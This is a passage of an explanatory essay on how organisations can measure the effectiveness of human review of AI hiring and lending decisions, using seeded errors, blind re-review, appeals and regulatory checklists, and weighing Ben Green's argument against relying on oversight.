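If the recruiters caught 24 of the 60, the catch rate is 40%. A standard approximation gives the 95% interval:

0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 60) = 0.40 ± 0.12

The true catch rate for errors of this kind could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 52%. The retailer can reject a claim that its recruiters catch two thirds of these errors, but it cannot tell whether they catch a third or a half. The hypothetical lender, whose review paid for itself only if it caught more than 33.5% of errors, could not decide from this result whether to continue the review. If the same share were caught, it would need around 220 seeded errors to raise the lower end of the interval above 33.5%.

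The directors' question about improvement is even harder to answer. If the recruiters catch 30 of 60 new errors the following year, their rate has risen from 40% to 50%, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The wrongful override rate is easier to estimate precisely because there are many correct outputs. If the recruiters reversed 12 of the 240 correct outputs, the rate is 5%, with an interval of roughly 2% to 8%.

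These intervals assume that each review covers a different file. If three recruiters each review the same 20 errors, an obvious mistake counts three times, and the real uncertainty is larger than the intervals indicate.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than the software's own. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security, Ghanem (2026) proposes dividing a checker's miss rate on a system's own flaws by the miss rate on flaws planted independently. If the recruiters miss 60% of the planted errors and 75% of the real ones, the ratio is 1.25, and they catch 25% of real errors instead of the 40% measured with planted ones. The retailer can reduce this bias by planting mistakes its software has made before. It should also plant them rarely, because recruiters who meet an error every hour will probably look harder than usual.

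### Deciding again without the score

A second recruiter can find such mistakes by deciding on the same file without seeing the score or the first recruiter's decision. Suppose Team B's manager doesn't know the figures in the first table. He has a second recruiter review the files for all 50 overridden outputs and a random fifth (190) of the 950 confirmed ones. She agrees with 20 of the overrides and disagrees with 30. She also finds 6 wrong outputs among the 190 confirmations, which suggests about 30 among all 950.

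The manager can now estimate that 50 outputs were wrong and that the team caught 20 of them, or 40%. The 30 unjustified overrides are 3.2% of the 950 right outputs. But the estimate is based on only 6 errors, so the team could plausibly have missed anywhere from 11 to 64 wrong outputs. Even if every judgement on the overrides was correct, the catch rate could be between about 24% and 65%.

The second recruiter makes mistakes too. If she misjudges 3% of correct outputs, she will produce about six such disagreements, and the errors that the first team seemed to miss may all be hers. If she and her colleagues share a prejudice against hotel work, they will agree about the receptionist, and the manager will record no error. The manager therefore needs someone with more time to settle the disagreements and check some of the agreements, preferably using evidence from outside the file.

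Hopkins's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes a court case in which independent checks exposed false transcripts. In *Arbuckle v Tanner*, AI-generated transcripts carried the name and signature of a real transcriber. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies, and contacted the transcriber, who had neither produced nor certified the documents. They could not have established that by reading the false transcripts more closely.

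A company can use the same kind of comparison to measure how software changes people's decisions. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a method for data in which people decide before seeing the AI's answer. The researchers counted how often people whose first decision differed from the AI's answer switched to it, both when it was right and when it was wrong. When the data had no first decisions, they compared people who received advice with a control group that did not.

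Suppose the software is wrong about 100 applicants. Recruiters without scores decide correctly on 70 of them, while recruiters with scores decide correctly on 56. The scores have spoilt 14 of the 70 decisions that would otherwise have been right, or 20%. The comparison works only if the two groups are similar, so the retailer should assign recruiters to them at random.

### Waiting for outcomes and appeals

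Later events can reveal errors that reviewers missed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a record for AI-generated research and development work that a company could adapt. For each output, it would include the type of human review, the defects found, their severity, and whether people found them during review, afterwards, or only once the output was in use. If reviewers found 24 defects and another 36 surfaced later, the reviewers caught at most 40%, since others may still be undiscovered.

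The retailer has to wait months for new employees' results, which also depend on each employee's manager. The larger problem is that rejected applicants have no results at all, like the jailed defendants in the bail studies. The retailer could interview 20 randomly chosen rejected applicants a month and hire the good ones. This would take about 20 hours a month and supply some of the missing outcomes.

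Appeals reveal some mistaken rejections. When an appeal overturns a decision that a recruiter confirmed, she probably missed an error. Counting these cases gives the company a minimum number of missed errors but not a rate, because the people who appeal are unlikely to be typical. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that people who don't appeal may not know the procedure or may fear that using it will count against them. It recommends testing whether people can use the procedure and checking that a different person re-examines the case.

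The success rate of appeals is also hard to interpret. Suppose 150 people appeal a lender's decisions and 30 succeed. The lender then simplifies the appeal form, 600 people appeal, and 60 succeed. The success rate has halved, but the lender is correcting twice as many mistakes.

### Time, reviewers and groups of applicants

Time per case is useful mainly for proving that a proper review did not happen. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a file may stay open for ten minutes while the reviewer does something else. Averages can also hide rushed reviews. If a recruiter averages five minutes per file, she may have spent ten seconds on each of 200 files and nearly fifteen minutes on each of the other 100. The manager should look at the spread of times and at whether she opened the CV.

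Comparing reviewers requires more data than most companies have. If each recruiter gets 20 seeded errors and one catches 6 while another catches 10, the difference may well be luck. Giving both the same files removes one cause of variation, but the sample is still small. If reviewers differ widely on many files, the retailer should first find out whether they understand the criteria differently, since the differences are not necessarily one person's fault.

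An overall catch rate can conceal differences between groups of applicants. Suppose 40 of the 60 seeded errors concerned younger applicants and 20 concerned applicants over fifty. The recruiters caught 20 of the first 40 and 4 of the other 20, so their overall rate was 40%, but it was 50% for younger applicants and 20% for older ones. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although its size is very uncertain. To check whether the errors in the older applicants' files were simply harder to catch, the analysts can plant the same error in two similar files and change only the details that suggest age.

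The retailer should also compare wrongful override rates. Recruiters who catch the same number of errors in both groups may still reverse more correct invitations for older applicants.

### When a measure becomes a target

Once a bonus or an appraisal depends on one of these figures, people can improve it without improving any decisions.

| Measure | How to make it look better | What to check as well |
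|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Change a few borderline outputs every day | A blind second review of the overrides |
| Catch rate | Override everything doubtful, or learn to recognise planted files | The wrongful override rate, with fresh planted files |
| Wrongful override rate | Confirm everything | The catch rate |
| Agreement with a second reviewer | Compare notes, or both follow the software | What each could see before deciding |
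| Later outcomes | Reject anyone unusual | Interviews with random rejected applicants |
| Number of successful appeals | Hide the appeals form, or refuse more appeals | Outside tests of the procedure |
| Time per case | Leave files open | The spread of times, and the catch rate |
| Gaps between groups | Override more often for one group, whatever the files contain | Both rates for each group |

The most common target, files per hour, works against all of them. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), reviewers have real authority only if such a measure doesn't hurt their careers when they override the system. The retailer can use team results to change workloads and training, and examine an individual's files only when something looks badly wrong. It can then still deal with a recruiter who never opens a CV.

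### What the ICO expects companies to show

*Human review*, from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists controls that auditors can check. Most establish that a reviewer was in a position to do the job or took some action, but few would show whether applicants got better decisions.

| ICO expectation | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|
| Authority and independence to challenge decisions | Reviewers were free to disagree |
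| A manageable caseload | They had time to review |
| Appropriate qualifications and training | They had preparation for the task |
| A log of overrides with reasons | They changed some outputs |
| A log of review decisions and what reviewers considered | Review occurred, if the entries are honest |
| Reports of test results to senior management | Managers received the results |
| Tests on a sample of decisions | Review helped, if the testers know the right answers |
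| A way to re-review or overturn decisions | The company can correct a reviewer's errors, and may learn how common they are |

The ICO also expects a test plan with a sample size, a target accuracy and an acceptable error rate. That plan concerns the AI system, but the retailer could set similar targets for its recruiters' final decisions. The ICO lists "mystery shopping", in which the company deliberately supplies misleading information to test reviewers, only as an option, but it is one of the few items on the list that could expose a reviewer who writes plausible reasons without reading the file.

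A logged override may not have changed the outcome. Hopkins describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found invented legal authorities in an AI-generated draft and prepared a corrected version. The uncorrected draft was filed anyway. The retailer should check that the applicants in a few overridden rejections received their invitations.

An auditor can reasonably start with a checklist because she can verify caseloads and training records within a day. But *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective, as the EU's AI Act requires it to be. In a newer checklist, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors EU institutions, also asks for performance indicators and an analysis of the causes after a failure, according to the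 law firm DLA Piper. An organisation could still choose the override rate as its indicator.

Employers may soon have to produce such evidence. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its coordinated enforcement in 2027. In Britain, the ICO is preparing a statutory code that courts will have to take into account. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* gives 2027 as the earliest likely date for the code to take effect.

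### Green's case against relying on review

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that an institution should first ask whether it ought to use an algorithm at all. By that argument, a company that measures its review and finds that recruiters catch few errors should ask this question before trying to train them better.

Ben Green examined 41 laws, proposals and other documents on human oversight of algorithms in the public sector. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. He compared these requirements with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably meet them. By promising oversight, the policies also make faulty systems seem safe enough to adopt.

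Green argues that if an agency expects its staff to override an algorithm frequently because it is inaccurate, the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it. Asking staff to correct the algorithm reassures the public, but staff often override it in the wrong cases.

One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a defendant's computer-generated risk score when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and if it does, the court should have examined whether it was good enough to do so.

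Oversight can also shift blame onto the people operating a system. After a facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the vendors also blamed the operators. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they had chosen to use a system that the chief said was wrong 96% of the time. EDPS (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, similarly argues that adding a person does not in itself ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability.

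Green's alternative would require an institution to justify a system before adopting it. The institution would first have to rule out unacceptable uses, which Green thinks include facial recognition by the police. For other uses, it would assess how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A well-tested algorithm could largely take over decisions that need little discretion, but an untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that need a lot. In cases between these extremes, people would decide, using the algorithm only as far as rigorous research shows that it helps.

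If people are to work with the algorithm, the institution would then test the two together. Developers would start with lay people in a laboratory, which is quick and can expose basic problems, and then test the professionals who would do the work. The institution would adopt the system only if the results suggested that people could oversee the algorithm and that decisions would improve. It would also need a plan for monitoring both the oversight and the decisions afterwards, and the public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve its report. Green models this last step on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

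The retailer could run a small version of the test before it signs a contract. Three recruiters would each assess 200 old applications whose recommendations are already known to be good or bad, half with scores and half without. At five minutes per file, this would take 50 hours in total.

### Objections to the proposal

Green may be too pessimistic about reviewers. He cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many incorrect scores. The later meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better on average than people alone. A company that compares recruiters who review software's output with recruiters who work unaided may therefore find an improvement, even if the reviewers catch few of the software's mistakes.

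Green's test would allow for that, because he asks whether the algorithm improves human decisions. But he makes human judgement the default in doubtful cases without asking for comparable evidence that it works. If the retailer's unaided recruiters are inconsistent or biased, applicants suffer for every month the retailer waits for a study. Green's partial answer is that an institution can reject an algorithm and still reform how its staff decide.

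Cost is a stronger objection for small employers. A shop that hires two people a year cannot plant 60 errors or run an experiment. Among larger British firms, 34% already name regulatory compliance as a barrier to adopting AI, according to figures in the ICO's impact assessment. EDPS (2026), the checklist for automated decisions, asks for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high and allows lighter methods where it is low, which could limit the burden. A vendor could also test reviewers once on behalf of many small customers, though its figures would hold only for reviewers with similar workloads. For the retailer, 50 hours is a modest amount of work when the software will decide hundreds of applications in every hiring round.

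Green notes that much of his analysis applies outside government, but his second stage, public approval, is the hardest part to apply to companies because it relies on democratic institutions that a retailer doesn't have. Unlike a defendant, who cannot choose another court, a job applicant can try another employer, although this helps her less if many employers use the same software. An outside auditor could examine the retailer's evidence and publish a summary, but could not refuse the purchase as a city council could. A company that voluntarily publishes a catch rate of 40% may look worse than a competitor that has never measured its own, so publication would work better if regulators required comparable figures from both.
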